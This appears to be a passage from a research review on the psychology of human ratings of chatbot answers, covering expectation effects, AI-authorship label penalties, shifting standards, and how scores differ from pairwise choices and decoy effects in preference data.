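Dandekar and colleagues then tested whether beliefs about ability affect real people's preferences. They collected data from 259 people through Prolific, a recruitment website. One group first watched a simulated car drive safely and overtake a slower car, while another watched it drift across lanes and crash. A control group saw no video. Everyone then judged 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, with one car in each pair driving faster and the other more cautiously. The faster style saved time but could end badly if the car didn't carry it out perfectly.

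After attention checks and some random removals to equalise the groups, the analysis covered 46 people per group. People who had seen the crashes preferred more cautious driving than people who had seen the safe car (p = 0.015). Cliff's delta was 0.31, which means that if we pick one person at random from each group, the probability that the one who saw the crashes has the more cautious preferences is 31 percentage points higher than the probability that the other person does. Neither group differed reliably from the control group.

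The analysis used only answers in which people said they were extremely confident, so it may not describe more typical judgments. The crashes may have changed what came to mind rather than what people believed about the car. Someone who has just watched an accident may prefer caution from any driver.

### From dogs and cars to chatbots

When people compare two single chatbot answers, the imagined policy's average cancels out like any other fixed reference, so the belief-based model predicts nothing new. A low opinion of chatbots can therefore raise a pointwise rating, but it can't change which of two answers a person prefers.

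A rater's beliefs about the assistant can still affect a pairwise choice if the conversation continues. In the earlier example, the assistant could either guess the tenant's country or ask first. A rater who believes that the assistant's answer would be worth only 5 even after it learned the country should prefer the guess, worth 6, with a probability of 73%. The regret model predicted a preference for the question because it assumes that the assistant would then give the best answer it could.

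Paid raters also know less about how a chatbot usually answers than the participants knew about how the dog usually behaved. They often see answers from several unnamed models and may never see how a model changes in response to their scores. They are therefore less likely than a chatbot's regular users to compare an answer with that chatbot's recent ones, and more likely to compare it with what chatbots in general produce or what they have heard chatbots can do.

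Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, used real chatbots to test the effect of people's beliefs about a model's ability. They gave each of 162 participants one of six models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 to Claude 4. A web page introduced the model, but for two thirds of participants it described a stronger or weaker one, so someone using GPT-3.5 might read that it was GPT-5. Participants then worked with the chatbot on an image, a job-application message and some humorous acronyms.

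Before using the chatbot, people rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average if the page oversold it and 4.79 if the page undersold it. Afterwards, the oversold group lowered its ratings and the undersold group raised them, but the oversold group's were still higher. The description seems to have acted partly as an anchor, pulling later ratings towards it. If people had judged the chatbot only by how far it exceeded or fell short of its description, the oversold group should have given the lower ratings.

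People came to view their chatbot more favourably when it exceeded their expectations and less favourably when it fell short. The standardised coefficients were 0.47 for changes in ratings of usefulness and ease of use and 0.50 for changes in ratings of intelligence. The quality of the finished work had no reliable relationship with either change. This evidence is limited because one self-report was used to predict another, and the AI judge that measured quality agreed only modestly with human raters. People also rated the chatbot as a whole, and they might react differently when scoring a single answer.

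Morabito and colleagues argue that public leaderboards based on users' preferences partly measure expectations. Their argument is more convincing when users know which model they are judging. On a site that hides the models' names until after the vote, advertising can affect the comparison only if users recognise a model by its answers.

### Rising standards on Chatbot Arena

If people compare chatbots with other chatbots, an unchanged chatbot should get worse ratings as the others improve. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found this pattern in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one, call a tie or say that both are bad. The study covered 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions had not changed.

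For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. The overall share was 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had enough votes early and late in the period to compare directly, and the share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Choices between the two answers were much steadier. In 2024, when visitors cast most of the votes, the stronger model's share of clear wins showed no trend. Chen and colleagues explain the difference by proposing that each voter has a threshold. A voter rejects both answers if neither is good enough, and otherwise picks the better one. Suppose the tenant's answer has a quality of 6 and appears beside one with a quality of 5. A voter with a threshold of 5.5 picks the tenant's answer, while a voter with a threshold of 6.5 rejects both, even though the tenant's answer is still the better one.

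Among voters whom Chen and colleagues could follow for at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month, so the change did not come only from new, fussier visitors. (They identified voters by network address, which several people can share.) Newcomers who arrived later also started out harsher. Their first recorded votes on a given pair were 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad" for each month that passed, so experience on the site can't be the whole explanation.

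People may also have asked harder questions as they learned what chatbots could do. Adjusting for the language, content and difficulty of prompts hardly changed the trend, which was still 1.30 points a month for easy English requests. But the log contained only labels for each prompt, not the text. For prompts that the log marked as recurring frequently, the estimate was 1.61 points with a standard error of 0.96, which is too imprecise to show whether harder questions explain the trend.

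Voters seem to have based their standard on chatbots in general. They didn't know which models they were judging, and their verdicts became harsher for almost every unchanged model with enough votes to track. The standard apparently moved slowly, because seeing stronger models in one comparison did not make a voter's next verdict harsher. By the end of the period, a typical model on the site would have been expected to score 78% against a typical model from the start. Yet "both are bad" votes made up 19.4% of all votes in the first month and 20.6% in the last.

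Nobody recorded which other chatbots these voters had used. Model quality on the site rose almost steadily over those months, so anything else that changed steadily in that time could also have contributed. Voters may have become better at spotting errors instead of raising their threshold. The votes also end in August 2024, so they can't show whether standards have kept up with the far stronger models people use now.

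### Familiarity and the chatbot style

Getting used to chatbots does not always make people harder to please. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots over repeated sessions, people rated the chatbot slightly more competent over time (d = 0.15) and its responses equally appropriate throughout. *Trapped by Expectations* (2025) reports that frequent ChatGPT users were more likely than others to say responses met or exceeded their expectations. In *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (2025), daily users of AI writing tools were more comfortable with AI text than less frequent users, and they trusted it more than people who rarely or never used such tools, though the differences were small.

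These findings are compatible with rising standards. People who dislike chatbots probably use them less, which would make frequent users look easier to please. Experience also helps people predict how a chatbot will respond, so regular users should be disappointed less often. And on the comparison account, standards would rise when people encounter better chatbots, which doesn't necessarily happen as they get to know one.

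People may also tire of the way chatbots write. Chatbots have a recognisable style. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) had models continue the same human-written passages before and after the training that turns them into assistants. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 9.2% of the continuations written before this training and 98.5% of those written after it.

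There is no direct evidence that this style loses its appeal with exposure. Anand and colleagues measured how detectable the style was, not whether readers liked it less after seeing a lot of it. Researchers could help test this by using their method for removing much of the style from a model's output, and showing people answers with and without the style over several months. Weariness with the style might also explain some of the harsher votes on Chatbot Arena, but Chen and colleagues could not check this because they did not have the text of the answers.

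## Comparing with a human expert or human writer

People who rate a chatbot's answer nearly always know that a machine wrote it. They may judge it by what they expect from a machine, or by what a skilled person would have written, as the customer-assistant wording in the InstructGPT instructions suggests. Psychologists have studied how people adjust their standards to the group someone belongs to, and many recent experiments have changed only a text's named author. Both give some idea of how raters judge a machine's work.

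### Good for a member of the group

The shifting standards model, which Biernat, Manis and Nelson proposed in 1991, is based on the fact that words such as "tall" and "good" have no fixed meaning. When people use them to describe a member of a group, they compare that person with what they expect of the group (the category norm), so a "tall" woman is tall for a woman. Psychologists call measures such as inches, dollars and ranks common-rule scales. These mean the same for everybody, so judgments made on them show what people actually expect.

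*Scale-dependent automatic shifts in brand evaluation standards* (Dimofte and Johansson, 2009) summarises the 1991 research, in which people read profiles of men and women and judged their financial success. The judges estimated higher annual incomes in dollars for the men, but rated the women higher on a scale from "financially very unsuccessful" to "financially very successful".

The same shift should appear when people translate words back into units. To test this, Biernat and Danaher (2011), in *Interpreting and reacting to feedback in stereotype-relevant performance domains*, had 46 students write an email as the president of a student organisation. All of them received the same lukewarm feedback on their leadership, and women and men found it equally negative. The students then estimated what letter grade and how much money the evaluator would have awarded them. When the researchers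 combined these estimates on a scale from 1 to 5, women averaged 1.96 and men 2.58. Women also thought the evaluator had held them to a lower standard. Because every student received feedback, the women may have expected lower grades from the start. Biernat and Danaher therefore added a no-feedback group to a follow-up study with Black and White students.

The model may also apply to products, which are closer to chatbots than people are. Dimofte and Johansson told 138 students about a new peanut butter made either by Planters, a peanut brand, or by Land O'Lakes, a butter brand. Students expected less from Land O'Lakes. On a scale from 1 to 10 points, they rated the Planters peanut butter 7.90 and the Land O'Lakes one 7.26. On a scale from "would not like at all" to "would like a lot", the ratings were 5.24 and 5.41, which did not reliably differ. Students seem to have lowered their standard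 for Land O'Lakes without raising it for Planters.

A chatbot rating from 1 to 7 is hard to classify as either of these two kinds of scale. It uses numbers, but a 6 has no unit, and the ends are usually labeled with words like "worst" and "best". If raters treat the numbers as degrees of "good", their standard can shift.

### What the model predicts for an AI's answer

Suppose people expect a chatbot's answers about deposits to deserve a 4 and a housing lawyer's to deserve a 7. They then read the answer to the tenant's question, which deserves a 6, labeled as either the chatbot's or the lawyer's. The label can affect their rating in two ways.

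It can change how good the answer seems, because people partly see what they expect to see. If μ is the expected quality and w the weight of that expectation,

perceived quality = (1 − w)q + wμ.

It can also change the standard. If m is a standard that applies to every author and s measures how far the rater moves from it towards the group's own standard,

standard = (1 − s)m + sμ.

The rating is 4 plus the perceived quality minus the standard. (This is a simplified version of the model, made to fit the tenant example.) The effect of the name is then

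rating as AI − rating as human = (s − w)(μ for humans − μ for AI).

With w = 0.25 and m = 5.5, the answer seems to be worth 5.5 when people think a chatbot wrote it and 6.25 when they think a lawyer did. A common-rule scale would show those two figures. The rating depends on s:

| How far the standard shifts (s) | Rating as a chatbot's answer | Rating as a lawyer's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fully (1) | 5.5 | 3.25 |
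| As much as perceived quality (0.25) | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Not at all (0) | 4.0 | 4.75 |

If raters fully shift their standard, the AI label raises the answer's rating even though they think less of its quality. This is the same pattern as in the income result. If the two effects are equally strong, they cancel out, and an experimenter who collects only ratings will conclude that the label has no effect.

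All of this assumes that people expect less from the chatbot. Someone who expects a chatbot to know more law than a friend does would hold it to a higher standard, and the effects would go in the opposite direction.

### Experiments that change only the author's name

The largest body of evidence goes against a full shift. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans) reports 16 experiments in which people read a poem or story and were told that either an AI or a person had written it. The text was the same either way. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) gives the total as 27,491 participants, and according to the business school Michigan Ross, the AI label lowered evaluations by 6.2% on average. Participants rated the texts on quality, creativity, enjoyment or appeal, the kind of words that should have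 let the standard shift in the AI's favour.

Raj and colleagues tried several ways to remove the penalty. It persisted when people judged coherence instead of artistry, when the stories were prize-winning ones by human writers, and when the author was described as a person who had used AI as a tool. In one experiment, some participants first read an article about how well AI handles emotions. This should have changed the penalty if it came from low expectations of AI's ability, but it made no reliable difference. The lower ratings were best accounted for by people finding the writing less authentic. That link is a correlation, and people may call a story inauthentic because they dislike it.

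Advice is closer than fiction to what people ask of chatbots. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) used 100 short pieces of advice to a friend facing a possible break-up, half written by people and half by GPT-4, and labelled them as human or AI independently of who wrote them. With 500 participants, the AI's advice scored 4.05 out of 5 for overall quality and the human advice 3.46, a difference of 0.53 standard deviations. Advice labelled as AI scored 3.60 and advice labelled as human 3.91, a difference of 0.26 standard deviations, or about half the effect of the real author.

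An earlier experiment by Festor and colleagues, with 641 participants, found no reliable effect of the label. The researchers had excluded nearly a third of the original participants because they did not recall what they had been told about the author. In the later experiment, the researchers repeated the label on every page. Whether an experiment finds a penalty may therefore depend on how prominently the label appears.

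*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found that the author label had no reliable effect on ratings of two 200-word stories by Claude. The 254 participants gave average scores of 4.72 out of 7 when the story had a human name on it, 4.52 when it had Claude's, and 4.37 when it had none. The difference between the human and Claude labels was about 0.14 standard deviations, and the study was too small to detect an effect of that size. People who felt negative about AI were more willing to recommend the story under a human name than under Claude's, but people who felt positive about AI showed no such difference.

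Participants in that study also estimated how long the author had spent on the story. The typical estimate was 148 minutes under the human name and 6 minutes under Claude's. The estimates show that readers noticed the label, but they are weak evidence of how good readers thought the story was, because minutes measure effort and people are right that an AI writes quickly. The result therefore differs from that of the income study, although both combine equal ratings in words with a huge gap on a common-rule scale.

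It matters whether people are told who wrote a joke or guess. In *Perceptions of AI engaging in human expression*, people rated jokes and guessed where they came from, and they gave the lowest ratings to those they attributed to AI. When the experimenters labelled the same jokes as human or AI, the ratings did not differ. People may have guessed "AI" because they already found a joke unfunny.

The same problem arises with poems. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reanalysed an experiment by Porter and Machery in which 230 people rated ten poems without knowing who wrote them, then guessed whether each was by a human or an AI. For each extra point they gave a poem's quality, on a scale from 1 to 7, people were 11.5 percentage points more likely to guess that a human had written it. They were often wrong, because they rated the AI poems higher (5.30) than the human ones (4.18). Another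 466 people were told beforehand, truthfully or not, who wrote each poem, and they rated poems 0.81 points higher when the label named a human poet instead of an AI program. The poet's fame may explain part of that gap, because the label gave a well-known name and not just the word "human".

*AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025) gave 654 people the first part of a story by GPT-4, and some of them believed that an acclaimed author had written it. *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) had 505 people judge the logic of comments on news articles, and half of the comments contained a fallacy.

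| Source | People | What they rated | AI label compared with human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raj and colleagues | 27,491 | Poems and stories | 6.2% lower on average |
| Festor and colleagues | 641 | Relationship advice | No reliable difference |
| Festor and colleagues, stronger label | 500 | Relationship advice | 0.26 standard deviations lower |
| Todasco and Cesare | 254 | Very short stories | No reliable difference |
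| Abel and Johnson | 654 | Part of a short story | 0.28 standard deviations lower |
| Chen and colleagues | 466 | Poems | 0.81 points lower out of 7 |
| Nahar and colleagues | 505, under five labels | Comments with a fallacy | 0.82 points lower out of 5 |
| Nahar and colleagues | The same 505 | Comments without one | No reliable difference |

None of these experiments found that an AI label reliably raised average ratings. If people do grade AI text as "good for an AI", this raises ratings too little to outweigh whatever lowers them. Experiments that found no difference in ratings don't rule this out, because the two effects could have cancelled out.

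"Penalty" may also not always be the right word. In a study by Nahar and colleagues, people who saw no label gave the fallacious comments 2.40 for logical accuracy, close to the 2.53 from people who thought an AI had written them. A human label raised the score to 3.35, so the difference there was a bonus for the human label. In the first advice experiment, by contrast, scores without a label were nearly the same as scores with a human label.

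### A different standard or a lower value?

An AI label could lower a text's rating because people think the text is worse, or because they think it is just as good but value it less coming from a machine. The label could also raise the rating if it led people to judge the text by a lower standard. Ratings alone can't separate these effects. It would help to also estimate quality by a common rule, such as the text's rank among a fixed set of unlabelled texts, and to measure what people give up to have the text.

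| What the AI label does | Rating in words | Estimated rank | What people would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers the standard | Higher | Same | Same |
| Makes the text seem worse | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Makes people value the same text less | Lower | Same | Lower |

Abel and Johnson came closest to making this comparison. They stopped the story in the middle and asked how much of a 50-cent bonus people would give up to read the end, and how many minutes of typing they would do for it. A random draw then set the amount required, so participants had a reason to answer honestly. The AI label lowered ratings of the story by 0.28 standard deviations, but the average amount people were willing to pay differed by only 0.2 cents and the typing time by 0.04 minutes. The data rule out an effect on payment larger than about 0.18 standard deviations.

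Lower ratings with unchanged payment fit none of the rows. One possibility is that some people used the rating to express an opinion about AI. About 37% of participants said they would pay more for human writing, and in this group the AI label lowered ratings by half a standard deviation but did not change payment. Another possibility is that payment measured something other than how good people thought the writing was, because people halfway through a story want to know how it ends, whoever wrote it, and 50 cents is not much money. In one experiment, Raj and colleagues also let people give up a 10-cent bonus for another piece of writing, and found no reliable effect of the label on whether they did. In that experiment, though, the label lowered ratings of appeal only when the AI had a name, a gender and a picture.

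Neither experiment had participants give a rank. Abel and Johnson came close with a rating question about whether the story deserved a place in a top literary journal. That standard is the same for every author, and the AI label had one of its largest effects on this rating. A low expectation of AI would produce that result, but the effect was also large on ratings of how authentic the narrator sounded, which have no such standard.

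An experiment could collect all three measurements for the tenant's answer. Researchers would tell some people that a chatbot wrote it, tell others that a housing lawyer did, and not name a source to the rest. Each person would rate the answer, rank it among five unlabelled answers, and decide how much of a bonus to give up for more advice from the same source. If naming the chatbot raised the answer's rating but didn't change its rank, that would be good evidence that people hold chatbots to a lower standard.

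Whether raters compare answers with a human's work matters less for training data when every answer comes from a chatbot and every rater knows it, because a standard applied equally to all the answers raises or lowers their scores together. When developers mix in answers by people, or raters guess that a person wrote one of two answers, raters might reward the answer that looks human even if it isn't better.

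### Human work on the other side of the screen

Researchers can also show raters real human work instead of asking them to imagine it. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2024), people read a news article and two summaries, one by a person and one by an AI model, and chose the one that gave the most relevant information clearly. They chose the human summary 45.0% of the time without labels, 60.8% with correct labels, and 23.5% when the labels were swapped. The pattern was similar for rephrased encyclopedia passages and persuasive texts. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the 45% is not evidence about current ones, but the quality of the summaries can't explain the 37-point difference between correct and swapped labels.

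The shifting standards model predicts this swing. According to the psychologists' society SPSP, people who compare members of two groups directly fall back on what they expect of each group, as they do when judging in units such as inches or dollars. Raters who compare two texts side by side can't grade one as "good for an AI". But a
 plain dislike of AI text predicts the same result, so the experiment doesn't favour either explanation. Zhu and colleagues worry that such a bias could enter RLHF. That seems most likely where raters know or suspect that a human wrote one of the answers, since the bias would affect two answers by the same chatbot equally.

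In blind comparisons, raters aren't told whether a person or an AI wrote each response, but the result still depends on which people did the writing. In Festor and colleagues' experiments, the human advice that lost to GPT-4 came from online participants rather than counsellors. The researchers had also told GPT-4 to sound human and selected the texts that earlier readers found most human. "Better than a person" therefore means something different in each study, and a rater whose form mentions "a human" has to guess what kind of human it means.

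OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, released in September 2025, compares AI work with the work of professionals. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations judge work such as legal briefs and spreadsheets without knowing which piece came from a fellow professional and which from an AI. At the benchmark's release, the judges rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI had reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2. Both figures are about a year old and predate the strongest current models.

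Because the professionals' work stays the same, a rise from 47.6% to 70.9% means that the AI's work improved relative to it. A rise in average ratings would not prove that. However, such a score becomes less informative as it approaches 100%. It also shows only which piece of work is better, so an AI's legal brief can beat a lawyer's poor one and still contain an error that loses the case.

### What a lay rater knows about an expert's answer

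Most people who rate chatbots are not lawyers or doctors. To compare the tenant's answer with a housing lawyer's, they have to imagine the lawyer's answer, and they may imagine one that is better or worse than a real lawyer would give. A real lawyer's answer would be worth 7, which gives the tenant's answer a 3 under the simple scoring rule. Someone who imagines a flawless lawyer's answer, worth 9, gives the tenant's answer a 1. Someone who has never heard of the law on double compensation may imagine a lawyer's answer worth only 5, and gives the tenant's answer a 5.

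Real experts may well be less capable than laypeople imagine. On HealthBench Professional, even doctors with unlimited time scored well below an AI system. A patient who marks a chatbot down for being less thorough than a doctor may be comparing it with an imagined doctor who is more thorough than real ones.

Nahar and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of how far lay judgments can depart from expert ones. Expert annotators had checked which comments contained a fallacy. Lay readers who saw no label mostly noticed that something was wrong with the fallacious comments. Readers who thought a person had written them rated them 3.35 out of 5, above the midpoint and not far below the 3.84 average for sound comments. These readers also finished about three minutes sooner than readers who saw no label or thought the comments were mainly written by AI, so they may have read less critically. A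 label naming an expert could have the same effect or a stronger one, but this experiment didn't include one.

Porter and Machery's experiment compared poems by human poets, including Chaucer, Shakespeare, Dickinson and Eliot, with imitations by ChatGPT 3.5. Ordinary readers rated the imitations more than a point higher. Critics would probably have preferred the real poems, but the experiment had no panel of critics. If a rating form had asked these readers whether a poem was as good as a great poet's, they would have judged it against their own idea of great poetry, which the real poems apparently didn't fit.

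Some experience in an art form doesn't necessarily stop people from assuming that a human made the work they like. Participants who wrote poetry were just as inclined as other participants to credit the poems they liked to a human. In a separate test with 50 pictures, Chen and colleagues found that people who called art their job or greatest passion identified the maker correctly 66.9% of the time, compared with 59.0% for people who knew nothing about art. Yet both groups tended to believe that a human had made their favourite.

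Experts may judge responses by a steadier standard than novices do. Dimofte and Johansson found that the shift between scales depended on how much people knew about the product. They argue that novices rely on what they expect of a brand, while experts look at the product's features. By analogy, a housing lawyer would check the deadline in an answer from either a chatbot or a colleague, while a layperson would rely on what they had heard about chatbots. Asking lay raters to imagine an expert's answer mostly measures what they think experts are like, so a developer who wants that comparison can instead hire experts to rate the responses or show raters an expert's answer.

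## The other answers a rater sees

Raters seldom see an expert's answer, but they often see another chatbot's. It may appear beside the answer they are judging, or they may have just scored it. These comparisons are easier to study than comparisons with imagined answers, because researchers can control which answers raters see and in what order.

### Judging answers together or apart

Psychologists call it joint evaluation when people see two or more options side by side, and separate evaluation when each person sees only one. People may prefer different options in the two cases. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary and planning to spend $10 to $50. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw only one dictionary would pay about $24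 for the intact one and $20 for the torn one. Students who saw both would pay clearly more for the torn one. The $4 gap between the separate groups could have been due to chance (p = 0.1), but the overall reversal was highly significant.

Hsee explains the reversal with the evaluability hypothesis. Some qualities are hard to evaluate independently because people can't tell how good a value is without something to compare it with. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is a defect. People who see only one dictionary therefore judge it mainly by its cover, while those who see both notice that one has twice as many entries and take that into account.

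A second experiment gave stronger evidence. Students set salaries for programmers to work in a computer language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5, while the other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9. Students knew what the grades meant but had little idea how experienced someone with 70 programs was. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reports that students who saw only one candidate offered $32,700 to the one with better grades and $26,800 to the more experienced one. Those who saw both offered the more experienced candidate more, $33,200 against $31,200.

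A second option isn't the only thing that makes a quality easier to judge. In an experiment with 202 students, one CD player had better sound and the other held more discs. The description gave sound quality as a distortion figure (0.003% or 0.01%), and all the students knew that lower was better. Some also learned that most models ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%. These are the average prices they would pay:

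| Did students know the range? | What they saw | Better sound, 5 discs | Worse sound, 20 discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Both players | $228 | $204 |
| No | One player | $212 | $256 |
| Yes | Both players | $222 | $186 |
| Yes | One player | $222 | $177 |

Once students knew the range, they valued the better sound even when they saw only one player.

Knowing the average helps people judge a score less than knowing the range does. Hsee and colleagues had 294 students rate a fictional university applicant from 0 to 10 based on a score from an unfamiliar test. When students knew nothing about the test, raising the score from 1,100 to 1,400 raised the rating only from 5.13 to 5.84. When they knew that these were the worst and best possible scores, the rating rose from 3.04 to 8.30. Students who knew only that the average was 1,250 distinguished scores below it from scores above it, but didn't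 reliably distinguish 1,300 from 1,400. Someone who knows only what a typical chatbot writes might likewise notice that an answer is better than usual but not whether it is good or excellent.

Tone and formatting are probably easy to judge in a single chatbot answer, since a rude reply or a wall of text is unattractive even with nothing to compare it to. The experiments on omission neglect suggest that completeness is harder to judge this way. Suppose one answer to the tenant is friendly and neatly laid out but omits the law on double compensation, while another explains the law in one dense paragraph. Lay raters who each see only one answer may rate the friendly one higher, but raters who see both can tell that it leaves out the law.

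Accuracy is also hard to judge alone, but a second answer helps less. If two answers give different deadlines, at least one is wrong, but the rater still doesn't know which. If both give the same wrong deadline, the agreement may make it look more credible. A housing lawyer already knows the deadline and the law, so the evaluability hypothesis predicts little or no reversal for lawyers.

Fully separate evaluation is hard to achieve. For *HelpSteer* (2023), NVIDIA's predecessor to HelpSteer2, about 200 annotators rated four answers to each prompt, scoring each answer independently of the other three. This was partly to limit cost, since the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of answers (four answers make six pairs, and ten make 45). But Hsee and colleagues point out that people who rate options one at a time may remember earlier options and compare new ones with them.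 They therefore treat joint and separate evaluation as the ends of a continuum, and a paid rater who scores hundreds of answers is somewhere in between.

### Scores and choices for the same answers

If joint evaluation changes preferences, choosing between two chatbot answers should sometimes give a different winner from scoring them separately. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested this with 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot. Thirteen people on Amazon Mechanical Turk scored single answers from 1 to 7, and another 13 chose the better answer in each pair or called them equal. The researchers combined three people's judgments in each format and checked whether the scores and the choices favoured the same answer:

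| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Scores and choices agreed | 40.6% |
| Scores tied, but people chose one answer | 27.5% |
| Scores differed, but people called the answers equal | 17.5% |
| Scores and choices favoured opposite answers | 14.2% |

Bansal and colleagues describe this as disagreement in about 60% of cases, but outright reversals make up only 14.2%. Most of the rest comes from ties. About 80% of the answers scored above 4, and many got a perfect 7, so raters had little room to score one good answer above another.

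Changing the format may also have added little to the usual disagreement between people. The researchers compared a fourth person's choices with the majority of the other three and found 62.7% agreement, counting half a point whenever only one side called the answers equal. Scores and choices agreed 63.1% of the time by the same rule. This comparison is rough because verdicts that combine three people's judgments should be steadier than one person's, so the format may still have had some effect.

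In a smaller test, Bansal and colleagues kept the same 1 to 7 scale and changed only whether the answers appeared together. They compared scores given to both answers in a pair at once with scores given to single answers. In 58% of 500 comparisons, the two sets of scores gave different winners, or one gave a winner and the other a tie. This test is closer to Hsee's design, but the description doesn't make clear whether people or an AI model gave the paired scores, and ties can again account for much of the disagreement.

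The study gives conflicting evidence on what raters attend to in each format. According to its summary, people gave dense answers higher scores when rating them alone but favoured accuracy when choosing between two. In one example that the study discusses in detail, people who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while people who scored the dense answer alone marked it down. The evaluability hypothesis could explain the first pattern, but the second suggests that density doesn't simply matter more when an answer is rated alone.

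Annotators' written reasons are not much clearer evidence of whether seeing two answers makes accuracy more important to raters. In HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues found words related to correctness in 49.4% of the justifications for preferences and words related to coherence in 49.5%. These annotators saw two answers, so researchers would also need reasons from people who saw only one.

Scores and choices agree much better when the same people give both while seeing the two answers together. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators score each answer and then choose between them. The difference between the helpfulness scores correlated at 0.90 with the strength of the preference. Annotators may have compared the answers while scoring them, or they may have made choices to match the scores they had just given. The researchers also discarded outlying judgments,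 which would raise the correlation.

Even so, choices contained information that the scores lacked. Annotators had a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores. A five-point scale can't show that one answer rated 3 is slightly better than another. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues also found that reward models learned poorly from preferences reconstructed from scores. They suggest that people have different expectations when they rate one answer than when they rank two.

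Choices also avoid some differences in how people use a scale. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compares scores with choices for aesthetic judgments. When annotators gave scores from 1 to 5, one person's average was 2.30 and another's was 3.65. Some used the extreme scores 10% of the time and others 81%. Individual annotators' rankings correlated with the group's at 0.714 to 0.870 when they came from scores, and at 0.777 to 0.923 when they came from choices. The improvement is modest, and the level of agreement may differ for chatbot answers.

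Comparing answers side by side has its own weakness, since it can make raters easier to distract. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, gave AI judges answers with added features that the judges liked but that did not make the answers better. These features flipped the preference in about 35% of cases when the judges chose between two answers, but in only 9% when they scored each answer. This may be partly because a small advantage can decide a close choice but be too small to change a score. People might be less easily distracted than these judges, or distracted by different features.

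Whether people score answers or choose between them can also affect which training method looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on choices, both from GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. They then compared the picks with answers from an older OpenAI model. When people chose between the answers, the picks of the model trained on choices won 45.1% of the time, those of the model trained on scores won 39.2%, and random picks won 33.9%. When people scored the answers, the two methods did about equally well, with gains of 4.3 and 5 points over random picks.

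### When a third answer changes the choice

Raters who rank several answers at once face a further problem, because adding an answer can change which of the others they prefer. The usual formula for such choices extends Bradley-Terry to a set S of any size:

P(A chosen from S) = exp(r(A)) / Σ exp(r(k)),

where the sum runs over every answer k in the set. Dividing the probability for A by the one for B gives exp(r(A) − r(B)), in which no other answer appears. If people choose A twice as often as B, they should still do so after a third answer joins the set. Economists call this assumption the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

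Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, describe three well-known effects that violate it. Suppose the tenant gets one answer that is thorough but hard to read and another that is clear but skips some steps, and raters are evenly split between them. The effects then predict the following:

| Effect | Third answer | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Attraction, or decoy | As clear as the clear answer, but with more steps missing | The clear answer gains on the thorough one |
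| Compromise | Even more thorough and even harder to read | The thorough answer, now in the middle, gains on the clear one |
| Similarity | Nearly identical to the thorough answer | The two thorough answers split their supporters, and the clear one leads |

In the last case, the formula gives each answer a third of the choices if all three have equal rewards. If the two near-copies split the people who like thorough answers, they get 25% each and the clear answer gets 50%. A rater relying on the formula would conclude that the clear answer is better, even though the original two answers were tied.

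Zhang and colleagues allow for these effects by letting an answer's value depend on the rest of the set:

u(A, S) = v(A) + Σ v(A; B) + Σ v(A; B, C) + ...

The first term is A's value by itself. The second adds the effect of each other answer B, the third adds the effect of each pair of other answers, and so on. v(A; B) is positive under an attraction effect, when B is a decoy for A, and negative under a similarity effect, when B resembles A. The compromise effect involves two extreme options, so it appears in the third term. If the clear and thorough answers have the same value by themselves and a decoy adds 0.5 to the clear answer's value, raters choose the clear answer exp(0.5), or about 1.65, times as often as the thorough one. If all the extra terms are zero, the formula reduces to the usual one.

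These effects could matter for data like InstructGPT's, because OpenAI split its contractors' rankings into pairs. Splitting a ranking assumes that the contractors would have ranked any two answers in the same order if they had seen only those two.

*Instructed to Bias* (2023) describes the classic test for a decoy effect, which Huber and colleagues introduced in 1982. One group chooses between two comparable products, and another chooses between the same two plus a decoy that is inferior to only one of them. The same design would work with chatbot answers as the options, but researchers have mostly used it with chatbots as the choosers. In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 picked job candidates and often favoured the one that a decoy made look good. The effect depended on how the decoy differed from the other candidates, and in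 an initial test GPT-4 showed none for mechanical engineers. GPT-4 also showed signs of a compromise effect, more so than GPT-3.5.

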